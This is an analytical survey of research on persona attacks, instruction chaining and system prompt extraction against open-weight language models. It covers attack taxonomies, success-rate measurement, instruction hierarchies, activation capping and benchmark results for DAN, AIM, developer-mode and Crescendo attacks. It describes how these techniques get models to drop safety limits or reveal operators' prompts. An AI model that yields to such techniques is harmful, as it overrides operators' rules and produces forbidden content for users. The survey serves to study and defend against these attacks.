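# Persona attacks, instruction chaining and system prompt extraction against instruction-tuned open-weight models

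## The three attack classes and what a success rate counts

A large language model takes in text and continues it. People who build products on such models steer them largely through instructions in ordinary language, which describe the model's job and the rules that apply. A prompt attack is an attempt to get behaviour that the model's developer or the product's operator ruled out, using only the ability to send the model text. Persona attacks give the model a character to play, instruction chaining combines several instructions or techniques, and system prompt extraction is an attempt to make the model reveal the operator's instructions.

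### Models, prompts, jailbreaks and injections

A newly trained language model only continues whatever text it is given. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on instructions paired with good replies, and usually on requests it should refuse. If the developer also publishes the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download and run, it is an open-weight model. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma are well-known families of such models.

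An operator who builds an application on such a model normally writes a system prompt, which comes before the user's messages and sets the model's task and rules. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection research, divides what the model reads into three parts: the system prompt, the user's message, and data such as retrieved documents, web pages or tool output. The model ought to follow the system prompt and the user, and treat the data only as material to work on. Vendors publish rankings that put the developer's safety rules first, then the operator, then the user, and give documents and tool output no authority. But all of this reaches the model as text, and any part of it can in principle influence what the model does next.

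A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. A prompt injection is an input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions in place of the operator's or user's. Many attacks are both, but some are only one or the other. Getting a support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, because the model's safety training doesn't forbid it. A manipulative request for dangerous content, sent to a model with no system prompt, is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override.

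### Two means and a goal

Suppose a school runs a homework helper on an open-weight model, with a system prompt that tells it to give hints but never full answers.

In a persona attack, the attacker assigns the model a character or identity so that it drops its usual limits. For example, a pupil asks a homework helper to play an older cousin who has already finished the exercise, and in that role it writes out the solution.

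Instruction chaining can take place over several turns, as when another pupil asks for the first step, then the next, then a check of the working, until the helper has given the whole solution. It can also take place in one message, as when the pupil asks the helper to translate the problem, solve it and set out the result as a table.

A third pupil uses system prompt extraction, also called prompt leakage, to get the helper to print the text the school wrote for it, including the rule about hints.

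Persona attacks and instruction chaining are means of attack, while system prompt extraction is a goal. A pupil could use the cousin persona over five turns to obtain the school's instructions, and that conversation would belong to all three classes. A table that ranks the three by success rate therefore compares different things. A typical persona test fixes the goal, often harmful content, and measures how well one means achieves it. An extraction test fixes the goal as obtaining the system prompt and may use any means. If extraction has the higher success rate, the reason could be that models protect their instructions less well than they refuse harmful requests, or that the testers used better techniques. A table with means in the rows and goals in the columns could separate these explanations.

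*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) includes a grid of this kind. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B-instruct-v1.0, an instruction-tuned model from the same university. Their nine tasks included eliciting bias, getting harmful information, uncovering a hidden word and extracting fragments of the system prompt. DAN, a widely circulated family of role-play prompts, succeeded in 7 of the 22 conversations that used it, and at least once on every task where students tried it, including system prompt extraction. So the overlap of means and goal occurs in practice. The 7 in 22 is weak evidence for anything more. Even if the conversations were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly lie between about 16% and 53%.

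### The same attacks, filed three ways

Published taxonomies classify these attacks differently, so "the rate for persona attacks" may not cover the same attacks in two papers.

PIAtlas, a taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, sorts attacks only by how the attacker builds the injected text. It has six classes: manipulating the instruction itself, faking a trusted source, obfuscation, social engineering, framing the situation, and constraining the form of the reply. Assigning the model a persona is one technique within framing the situation, while a user who claims a role for himself, such as posing as the boss, is using social engineering. The taxonomy excludes the attack's goal and the way it spreads over turns, which they treat as delivery. They compared 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes with their six classes, and 779 matched at least one. The other 709 described something else, such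 as the attacker's goal or how the text arrives.

Giarrusso and colleagues group attacks into seven families by the mechanism that gets past the safeguards. They put role play under impersonation and fictional scenarios, and gradual escalation over several turns under "data poisoning", a confusing label because elsewhere in the field it means tampering with a model's training data. Extraction appears only as a task, not as a family.

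Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, built their hierarchy of attacks from 932 papers, using a language model for the extraction and most of the classification. Their headline figure of 507 is the number of end points in the hierarchy: 430 attack types and 77 methods for generating attacks. For 106 of the 507, no paper in the collection described an example. Role-playing and multi-turn manipulation both come under jailbreaking, while system prompt extraction has seven entries under information disclosure. They reserve "prompt injection" for instructions that arrive through outside data, whereas Damianakis and Psounis apply the term when a user talks a chatbot out of its operator's rules.

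| Attack | Damianakis and Psounis | Giarrusso and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | A technique under scenario framing | Role play, under impersonation and fictional scenarios | Role-playing, under jailbreaking |
| Several techniques in one prompt | Several labels on one text | Several labels on one conversation | One entry for hybrid attacks, under jailbreaking |
| Escalation over several turns | Outside the taxonomy, as delivery | Incremental poisoning, under data poisoning | Multi-turn manipulation, under jailbreaking |
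| System prompt extraction | Outside the taxonomy, as a goal | A task, with no family of its own | Seven entries under information disclosure |

Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks, using a language model whose output one of them checked by hand on a sample of 300 records. The median template combines two classes and three techniques, and only 38.3% stay within a single class. The class that includes personas, "framing the situation", appears in 13.6% of templates, or roughly 630. About 480 of those also use social engineering. Most come from one benchmark, BrowseSafe, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere, but it suggests that personas are rarely used alone. Chaining, in the broad sense of combining techniques, is close to the norm for prompt attacks. To isolate its effect, researchers have to compare attacks with and without the added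 technique.

Benchmarks also cover the attack classes unevenly. Damianakis and Psounis found no template that reframes the situation in four benchmarks commonly used to test defences for AI agents (AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn), so a defence can score well on all four without being tested against a persona attack. Iyer and colleagues checked benchmarks against a grid of four attacker targets by six techniques. HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo together cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, and three further benchmarks add none. The covered cells include information theft only through planted outside data, so none of the six benchmarks tests whether a user can persuade a chatbot to give up its system prompt. The audit did not include Raccoon, a benchmark with its own categories of extraction attack, so the gap in extraction testing is narrower than the grid suggests.

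Extraction attacks were also hard to classify. Two experts independently classified 115 attacks for Iyer and colleagues and chose the same cell 86.1% of the time, but they disagreed on 6 of the 15 information disclosure cases. Some of the disagreements were about which technique a prompt extraction attack used, such as a plain instruction or a disguised one. One would expect this, because extraction is defined by its goal rather than by its technique.

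### Who the attacker is

Someone who has a model's weights can retrain it or interfere with how it generates replies, so they have little need for a clever prompt. Prompt attacks matter most when someone else runs the model and the attacker can only send it text.

In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested ten small open-weight models, of 1 to 7 billion parameters, because universities, small companies and operators of edge devices run models of this size on their own hardware. These operators often lack the resources to retrain a model or attack it systematically before release. They also cannot monitor all use centrally or quickly patch a weakness for every user at once, as a company can when it serves a closed model through its own interface. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*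 also notes that closed models typically have external defences, whereas open-weight models depend mainly on their internal safeguards.

Researchers usually assume that such an attacker has limited knowledge and access. In Damianakis and Psounis's threat model, the attacker cannot see inside the system. He knows whether the system prompt is for a chatbot or an agent, but not how it is worded. He either types into the user's field or plants text in something the model will later read, such as an email or a web page.

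Open weights help this attacker because, as Jaiswal and colleagues point out, anyone can download the model and probe it offline for as long as they like. An attacker who knows which model an application uses can test attacks on an identical copy and send the application only those that worked, so the operator's logs may record only one of hundreds of attempts. These tests are imperfect because the operator's system prompt, settings and filters differ from the attacker's.

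This preparation does not reveal the system prompt, which is not part of the weights. The operator writes it and supplies it when the application runs, so it remains secret even when every parameter of the model is public. To extract it, the attacker has to go through the running application. Open weights help only indirectly, by letting him practise on system prompts of his own.

### Successes, attempts and repeated tries

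The standard measure of all these attacks is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the attack success rate as the fraction of attacks judged successful, and they treat this observed fraction as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which requests the testers sampled, and the conditions of the attack, such as whether the attacker developed it on the target model or on another one. If any of these differs between two tests, their success rates estimate different quantities. They liken comparing such rates to comparing the two-year survival rate under a new medical treatment with the three-year rate under the old one, which nobody would do.

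The numerator depends on the judge, which is the model, rule or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Jaiswal and colleagues used a separate language model as judge, and people checked a subset of its verdicts. Their rules count a reply that begins with a refusal and then gives partial unsafe help as a success for the attacker, and an empty reply as a failure. A team that required full compliance would report a lower rate from the same transcripts, even if the judge made no errors. For extraction, a judge might require the entire system prompt or accept a fragment, as in the Rome task.

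A success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The students in Rome produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 succeeded, a rate of 13.6%. Each conversation contained about three attacking messages, so counting messages instead would lower the rate to roughly 4.6%. The published rates by family also need care, because most conversations carry several labels. Impersonation succeeded in 15.1% of the conversations that used it, against 6.4% where students used no technique, but the 15.1% includes the effect of any other techniques used in the same conversations.

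Then there is the question of how often the attacker may try. Call the chance that a single attempt succeeds p. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p = 0.13, close to the rate in Rome, and k = 10, all ten attempts fail with probability 0.87^10, about 0.25, so at least one succeeds about 75% of the time. Five attempts give 50% and twenty give 94%. One laboratory could therefore correctly report 13% and another 75% for the same attack on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues call the single-attempt rate one-shot, and use Top-1 for the rate when testers sample many responses and keep the best. They distinguish two versions of Top-1, one in which the judge picks the best response and one in which the attacker's own scoring tool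 does. Only the judge's version matches the formula. A real attacker has to recognise a success, which may be difficult with a system prompt he has never read, since a model can also invent a plausible one.

The 75% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance p of success and that attempts are independent. If the model always grants 13 of 100 requests and never grants the other 87, the success rate per attempt is 13%, and the share of requests granted at least once in ten tries is also 13%. If half the requests succeed 26% of the time and the other half never do, the rate per attempt is again 13%, but about 48% of requests succeed at least once in ten tries. Whenever the chance varies from request to request, applying the formula to the average rate overstates the effect of repetition.

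Success rates vary by task and by prompt. In Rome, the task of getting round an arbitrary restriction in the system prompt had a success rate of 48%, far above the overall figure. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts repeatedly at different temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. The average one-shot rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution of success across individual prompts changed greatly. With no randomness, a model gives the same reply every time and repetition gains nothing, so two models with equal one-shot rates can differ widely in how well they resist repeated attempts. Only repeated trials on each request can show this difference.

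An attacker who learns from failure has the opposite effect, because his tenth attempt is better than his first. Damianakis and Psounis found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public attack competitions reached their objective. At a constant and independent 2%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 35 tries. But the entrants in one of the competitions were revising their attacks against a live defence, and many of their failures were presumably steps towards an attack that worked. In preliminary trials, Damianakis and Psounis let an automated attacker refine its injections against recent models, including the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B. They distinguish the share of attempts that succeed from the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds, and so far they describe the second only as high.

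## Explanations from theory and from measurements inside models

A success rate measures how often an attack works, but not why. Researchers have proposed explanations based on how developers train models, and have tested some of them by measuring activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text.

### Two ways safety training fails

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two reasons why a model may refuse a plain request but comply with the same request in another form.

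One proposed explanation is called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two aims against the third. Such a prompt might include harmless-looking instructions about style that leave no natural room for a refusal. The model follows them because its training penalised refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply has begun in a cooperative tone, a refusal is unlikely to follow.

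The second is mismatched generalisation. A model's initial training covers a far wider range of text than its safety training, so the model may understand a request in an unusual encoding or format without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested the first idea by changing the instructions and keeping the rest of the attack. When they reversed a set of rules that discouraged refusal, GPT-4 produced no forbidden content on any prompt in their dataset, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just their number or oddity. They also designed new attacks from the two principles. These succeeded on over 96% of the test prompts, but this is weaker support because an attack can work for a reason its designer didn't have in mind. All the models they tested were closed ones from early 2023, so they could observe only inputs and outputs. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities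 in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis and the causes as insufficiently understood.

The competing-objectives explanation fits persona attacks best. According to Wei and colleagues, DAN, the role-play family that the students in Rome used, exploits instruction following by giving the model many directions for playing a character, and text continuation by fixing how the character's replies begin. But detailed directions for playing a kindly librarian would engage the same two objectives, so this doesn't fully explain why some characters lead to harmful replies and others don't.

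Mismatched generalisation may explain why instruction chaining works. *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) points out that developers use little multi-turn dialogue in safety training, and that their testers usually stay on one topic per conversation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because safety training did not cover the combination. If so, a combination should succeed more often than any of its techniques alone, which a controlled test can check.

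Neither failure mode explains much about system prompt extraction. The school's rule about giving hints is not harmful content, so training to refuse harmful requests gives the model no reason to withhold it. If the school has asked for confidentiality, the conflict is between the school's instructions and the pupil's, rather than between helpfulness and safety. If it hasn't, there is no conflict, and the model does what the pupil asks. Explaining extraction therefore requires knowing how a model weighs the operator's instructions against the user's.

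### Why the system prompt has no built-in protection

Chatbot software joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. The model applies the same weights and operations to every token. Special tokens mark where each part begins, but nothing in the standard design makes the model obey one part over another, so any priority has to come from training.

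In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare a model that gives all instructions equal priority to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. At OpenAI, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the system message above the user, and the user above web pages and tool output. The training examples followed lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with the higher ones. If an instruction conflicted, the example response was either a refusal or the answer the model would have written without seeing that instruction. For extraction, they trained the model to refuse to repeat its system message but still answer simple questions about it, such as whether it can browse the web.

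Wallace and colleagues found that robustness to system prompt extraction rose by 63% compared with a copy of the model trained without these examples, the largest gain they reported. They counted an extraction as successful if the reply contained more than half of the words in the system prompt. Resistance to jailbreaks also rose by over 30%, although they had left jailbreaks out of the training data, and they took this as a sign that the model had internalised the hierarchy. However, they placed the jailbreak text in the system message, which has the most authority in the hierarchy, so a model that had learned only to rank its sources would have obeyed it. The training may instead have made the model more likely to refuse anything that looks like an attack. That would fit the two tests on which the model did worse than the copy, one using harmless requests combined with jailbreak text and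 the other using innocent questions about the system prompt. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how six models prioritize system prompts and user messages. They gave each model a task with one formatting rule in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message, for example at least ten sentences and fewer than five. A program checked which rule each reply followed. When given only one rule, the models followed it between 74.8% and 90.8% of the time. When the rules conflicted, the models followed the system prompt's rule much less often, on average 9.6% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, 10.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.4% for Llama 3.1 70B, all open-weight models from 2024. The three closed models followed it 29.9% to 45.8% of the time.

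Geng and colleagues tested each pair of conflicting rules twice, swapping which rule was in the system prompt and which was in the user's message. A model that ignored the source and always followed the same rule in each pair would therefore obey the system prompt about half the time, excluding replies that obeyed neither rule. The open-weight models were so far below half that they must have favoured the user's message. But the user's message always came last, so they may have favoured the most recent instruction rather than the user. A conflict over length also differs from an attack, because a model that lets the user have a short answer might still refuse to reveal its system prompt.

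Instruction-hierarchy training may partly explain the difference between models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini rarely pointed out the conflict in their replies, but when they did, they followed the user's rule less than 1% of the time, compared with 37.7% for Llama 3.1 70B. Geng and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's training. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of conflict, it improved only inconsistently on the two kinds they had held out.

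Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked for signs of the conflict between system and user rules inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an enlarged version of the same dataset. Simple classifiers could predict which rule the model would follow from its activations before the first word of the reply. Zeng also estimated how much each rule pushed the model towards its first word. The system's and user's rules pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of cases, and the system's rule prevailed in only about 11% of those. When the user's message presented one rule as the majority view and the other as a minority view, the rules opposed each other in 16.4% of cases, and the majority's rule prevailed in about 72% of those. (The caption gives the 11% and 72% as shares of all prompts, which cannot be right because the 72% would be part of the 16.4%.) The model's activations thus reflect some conflicts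 between system and user, but the model usually does not resolve them in the system's favour.

These measurements are correlational. Zeng then tried to strengthen the system's influence by shifting the model's activations by the average difference between majority-view prompts and system-user prompts. On a test question with conflicting word limits, replies got shorter whether the system or the user had asked for brevity, so the intervention did not restore the system's priority.

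*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a training scheme with five levels of authority. According to the paper, no earlier published method trains more than three or four levels or makes the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) still uses Geng and colleagues' formatting conflicts as a benchmark.

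### A statistical argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue in *Mission Impossible* that, under certain assumptions, better training cannot remove jailbreaks altogether. They split a prompt into a concept (the information requested) and a query (the wording around it). The attacker may change the query but not the concept. A persona changes the query, as does placing the request in an imaginary world, which is one of their examples.

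They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query only changes how likely each one is. They also assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't eliminate them, and that an attacker can reword the query to shift the model's distribution over answers towards harmful ones by a distance of up to ε.

Their first result is that a model which fits its training data well will also reproduce the harmful part of that data. The second concerns the model after safety training. They count a jailbreak as found once the harmful answers together reach a small probability p, at which point the attacker needs about 1/p samples to get one. The chance that an attacker can find such a prompt is at least

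1 − γ × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

where n is the number of possible answers and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term a rises with the number of harmful answers among the n. The factor γ describes the outcome of training: it is 1 if training could equally well have produced any distribution over the answers, and it is large if training reliably produces models in the safest region, beyond the attacker's reach.

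Suppose a = 0, n − 1 = 10,000 and ε = 0.02. Then Φ(2) is about 0.977, so with γ = 1 the attacker has at least a 97.7% chance of success. With γ = 40 the guarantee drops to about 9%, and above 44 the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. "Unavoidable" therefore applies to models that training has not concentrated strongly enough in the safe region. Su and colleagues think such strong concentration is unrealistic, because a harmful concept has far more possible harmful answers than developers can match with safe ones. But they do not measure γ for any real model, and they assume the attacker's reach ε rather than deriving it.

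The theory also covers the three attack classes unevenly. It suits a persona in a single prompt, but Su and colleagues say it may not fully account for conversations of several rounds. It mostly doesn't cover system prompt extraction, because its argument starts from harmful material in the training data, which usually doesn't include an operator's system prompt.

The theory led to a change in training. Preference training, which rewards the replies people prefer, normally penalises a model for moving far from its earlier version, and that version still gives harmful answers some probability. For harmful prompts, the changed method instead compares the model with its earlier version's response to the same prompt plus a safety reminder. Across eleven test methods, this lowered the average attack success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 prompts from AdvBench,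 another set of harmful requests. The model's score on a helpfulness test fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The gains are modest but useful whether or not the theorem describes real models.

### Persona as a direction inside the model

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its research partners, measured what a persona prompt changes inside a model, which neither the failure modes nor the theorem identifies. The study used three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B (2024), Llama 3.3 70B (2024) and Qwen 3 32B (2025).

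Researchers had several models each play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under five different system prompts per role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the replies in which the model adopted it, and they separately averaged the activations over the model's ordinary replies as an assistant. The assistant axis is the difference between the assistant average and the average of all the roles. A reply's position on this axis indicates how assistant-like the model is in that reply.

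They then ran 1,100 persona attacks from an existing dataset, each of which pairs a harmful question with a character likely to comply. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the attacks produced harmful replies, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received only the question. A language model judged the replies and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

To test whether distance from the assistant makes replies harmful, Lu and colleagues first looked for a correlation. They gave the models a role and an innocent question, recorded the reply's position on the axis, and followed up with a harmful question. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Squaring these suggests that position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The character's nature also matters. Angel and demon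 lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Competing objectives does not explain this difference between characters.

They also intervened. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end during persona attacks reduced harmful replies significantly, and pushing them the other way increased them slightly. In Qwen and Llama they tried a gentler method, activation capping, which changes an activation h only when it falls too far from the assistant end:

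h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ; otherwise the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. Capping activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful replies to persona attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four capability tests. The layers and threshold were chosen using results on these same tests, so the effect on new attacks might be smaller.

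Unlike the correlations, the interventions are evidence of cause, because changing a model's position on the axis changed how often the attacks succeeded. They do not show that the attacks work by replacing the assistant's identity. In one case study, Qwen with capping still accepted the role of a broker in inside information, but it refused the harmful requests or steered them towards legal alternatives. The axis may combine a sense of being the assistant with a general tendency to avoid harm, and that tendency could account for most of the effect. Many attacks also still succeeded after the 60% cut, so either the axis is only part of the mechanism or capping controls it imperfectly. None of the three models was a frontier model, and Lu and colleagues switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so the result may not apply to newer open-weight models that reason before they answer.

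### What a gradual attack looks like from inside

In the broker conversation without capping, practical questions gradually brought Qwen back towards the assistant end, until it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Attacks that escalate over several turns often consist of ordinary questions like these, and they still succeed.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that starts with innocuous questions and builds on the model's own answers. The models tested were Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) and a version hardened with circuit breakers, a form of fine-tuning that disrupts the internal representation of harmful text so that the model cannot continue. Another language model ran the attack 20 times for each of ten harmful objectives, with up to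 ten turns per run. An automated scorer marked 64.2% of attacks on the original model as successful and 54.2% on the hardened one. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks that the fine-tuning had not covered.

The 54.2% figure is less reliable than it looks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the scorers did not always apply their definition of success, and for the detailed analysis they ran five attacks by hand. Some runs also seem to be missing. Twenty runs per objective can only give multiples of 5%, but the rates for the hardened model include 7.1% and 94.4%, which match 1 of 14 and 17 of 18. Working back from the rates gives a total of about 83 successes in 153 runs. With so few runs, the ten-point difference between the two models could be chance. The difference from 3.8% is too large to be chance, though different objectives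 and scoring may contribute to it.

To study the five manual attacks, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from harmless and harmful single-turn exchanges. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on new examples of that kind. The researchers then took the final, harmful reply of each attack and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model saw. The share of the reply's words that the classifiers labelled harmful fell as the model saw more turns, usually dropping sharply between one turn and two. This share rose considerably when they replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content. Hiding the model's own earlier answers raised it in some attacks but barely raised it in others.

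They also pasted the whole conversation into a single user message, without the markers that identify the model's replies. The classifiers' results barely changed, and the attack generally still worked. In these five conversations, then, the model made little use of the markers, which fits the view that markers of this kind affect a model only as much as it has been trained to use them.

The experiment changed the context while keeping the final reply the same, so it shows that context alters how the model represents harmful text, but not that this altered representation makes the model comply. To test for that effect, the researchers would have had to change the representation directly, as Lu and colleagues did with the assistant axis. The researchers also examined only successful attacks, so failed ones might show the same pattern. They acknowledge that classifiers trained on single exchanges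 may react to some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations.

The two studies suggest that a persona attack moves the model away from its usual assistant character, while gradual escalation may leave that character intact. Lu and colleagues found that how-to questions and technical explanations keep a model near the assistant end of the assistant axis, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the surrounding conversation makes the harmful reply look benign. If so, activation capping should help much less against escalation than against personas. Measuring the assistant axis during Crescendo attacks would test this.

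## Persona attacks in fixed-prompt tests

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, most persona attacks drew harmful replies from three open-weight models. To see whether other personas do the same to other models, researchers usually run fixed-prompt tests, in which they send the same set of prompts to every model and count the replies that a judge scores as harmful. These tests are easy to repeat, but a low rate of harmful replies may mean either that the model resists personas in general or that its developer trained it to refuse those particular prompts, many of which have been public for years.

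### The "Do Anything Now" prompts

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that users shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The earliest DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompt in the collection dates from 8 January 2023 and tells ChatGPT to become a character bound by no rules. Within weeks, later families were combining personas with other techniques, such as a claimed special mode or an order to discard earlier instructions. One of these families averaged 934 tokens per prompt, against 426 for the original DAN family.

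Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the eleven largest families, 55 in all. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and asked each question five times. An attempt counted as successful only if the reply answered the question, rather than refusing or describing the subject in general terms.

On GPT-3.5, the average success rate over all 55 prompts was 68.5%, and the most effective prompt reached 99.8%. On three open-weight models from spring 2023, with 6 to 7 billion parameters, the most effective prompt reached 97.3% (ChatGLM), 95.0% (Vicuna) and 93.9% (Dolly). These are the best results out of 55, so an attacker who picked a prompt at random would have done worse. Dolly answered 85.7% of the questions without any attack, so its figure has little to do with personas.

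A persona can even cause a refusal. GPT-3.5 answered a plain request for a series of political campaign emails, but refused the same request when one of the attack prompts gave it a persona with quite different interests. On some topics that the models rarely refused, such as political lobbying, plain questions succeeded more often than the attacks.

These prompts later became less effective on ChatGPT. When Shen and colleagues tried them on the version that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, 70.9% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But the new safeguard seems to have detected wording more than personas. The most effective prompts succeeded 47.7% of the time on the new version, and 85.7% of the time after the researchers changed a tenth of the words.

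OpenAI could make this change for every ChatGPT user at once. A downloaded model stays as it is, so any decline among open-weight models can appear only between releases.

### Where persona prompts rank among seventeen attacks

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu et al., 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models, using 160 questions in 16 categories of forbidden content. Three of the attacks are fixed prompts written by people, chosen because they had the most votes on a website that collected jailbreaks until May 2023. One, known as AIM, assigns the model an unscrupulous fictional character. The other two tell the model that it is running in a developer mode. They are borderline persona attacks because they claim a privilege more than they assign a character.

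AIM succeeded 62% of the time on average, which puts it seventh of the 17. The two developer-mode prompts tied for twelfth place at 43%. The same questions without any attack succeeded 42% of the time, so on average the developer-mode prompts gained almost nothing. The averages hide a sharp split between models, as the results for the six models with open weights show:

| Model | No attack | AIM | Developer mode (two prompts) |
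|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (2023) | 52% | 99% | 91%, 89% |
| ChatGLM3 6B (2023) | 38% | 93% | 79%, 65% |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 31% | 13% | 14%, 20% |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 39% | 0% | 2%, 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 39% | 0% | 0%, 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 49% | 100% | 56%, 52% |

On the Llama models, the persona prompts did worse than no attack. Llama 3.1 answered every question about adult content when it was asked plainly, but none when any of the three prompts was added. Chu and colleagues conclude that strongly aligned models react to the jailbreak text as well as to the question. The three prompts had been public for about a year when Meta released Llama 3, so its safety training may well have included them or similar prompts.

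A zero for Llama 3.1 therefore shows only that it resists three famous prompts, not personas in general. Lu and colleagues' 1,100 persona attacks succeeded at least 65% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, a later and larger model from the same family. Their questions and judge were different, but a general resistance to personas should have shown up there too. Old prompts can also work on newer models. AIM succeeded on every question with DeepSeek-V3, which came out after Llama 3.1.

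The choice of questions also affects the averages. Without an attack, questions about illegal activities succeeded 3% of the time and questions about adult content 83%. Averaged over all 17 attacks, the success rate rose to 42% for illegal activities and fell to 64% for adult content. A single average per attack combines these gains and losses, so it understates how much an attack can raise the success rate on questions that models normally refuse.

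The ranking also compares attacks tested under different conditions. Each persona prompt is a fixed text with one reply per question, whereas many of the other attacks could revise their prompts up to 50 times for each question, and one counted as successful if any of 50 replies was harmful. Five attacks ran only on the five smaller open-weight models, and on those models alone AIM averages 41% and drops to tenth. Four of the automated attacks, including the two with the highest averages, start from jailbreak prompts that people wrote. Because the study ranks particular prompts and programs, it doesn't show how personas as a technique compare with the alternatives.

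### Ten small models without defences

Jaiswal and colleagues tested newer, though small, open-weight models. They sent 94 "prompt injection" prompts to ten models and 73 "jailbreak" prompts to six, with no filters or other defences. They took the prompts from online forums, code repositories, research papers and public datasets, and wrote some variants themselves. People checked the judge model's verdicts, corrected its errors and used the corrections to improve its instructions.

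Despite their different names, both sets are jailbreak tests as this report uses the term, though their prompts differ. In both, the attacker succeeds if the model produces content that its safety rules forbid, and the injection test does not describe an operator's task for the attacker to override.

| Model | Injection set: harmful replies out of 94 | Jailbreak set: harmful replies out of 73 | Jailbreak set: safe replies | Jailbreak set: timeouts |
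|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 67 (71.3%) | 8 | 47 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59 (62.8%) | 49 | 4 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 32 (34.0%) | 1 | 54 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29 (30.9%) | 7 | 35 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | not tested | – | – |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0 | not tested | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | not tested | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0 | not tested | – | – |

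Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that model size alone does not explain safety. Their injection results hardly support this, because every model below 2 billion parameters gave harmful replies and no model of 3 billion or more did. Their jailbreak results support it better. Llama 3.2 3B gave no harmful replies on the injection set but 36 on the jailbreak set, where the smaller Llama 3.2 model gave 7. Qwen3 1.7B had the worst result on the injection set but gave only 8 harmful replies out of 73 on the jailbreak set. Because the models' ranking changes this much between the two sets, neither gives a stable measure of how safe a model is.

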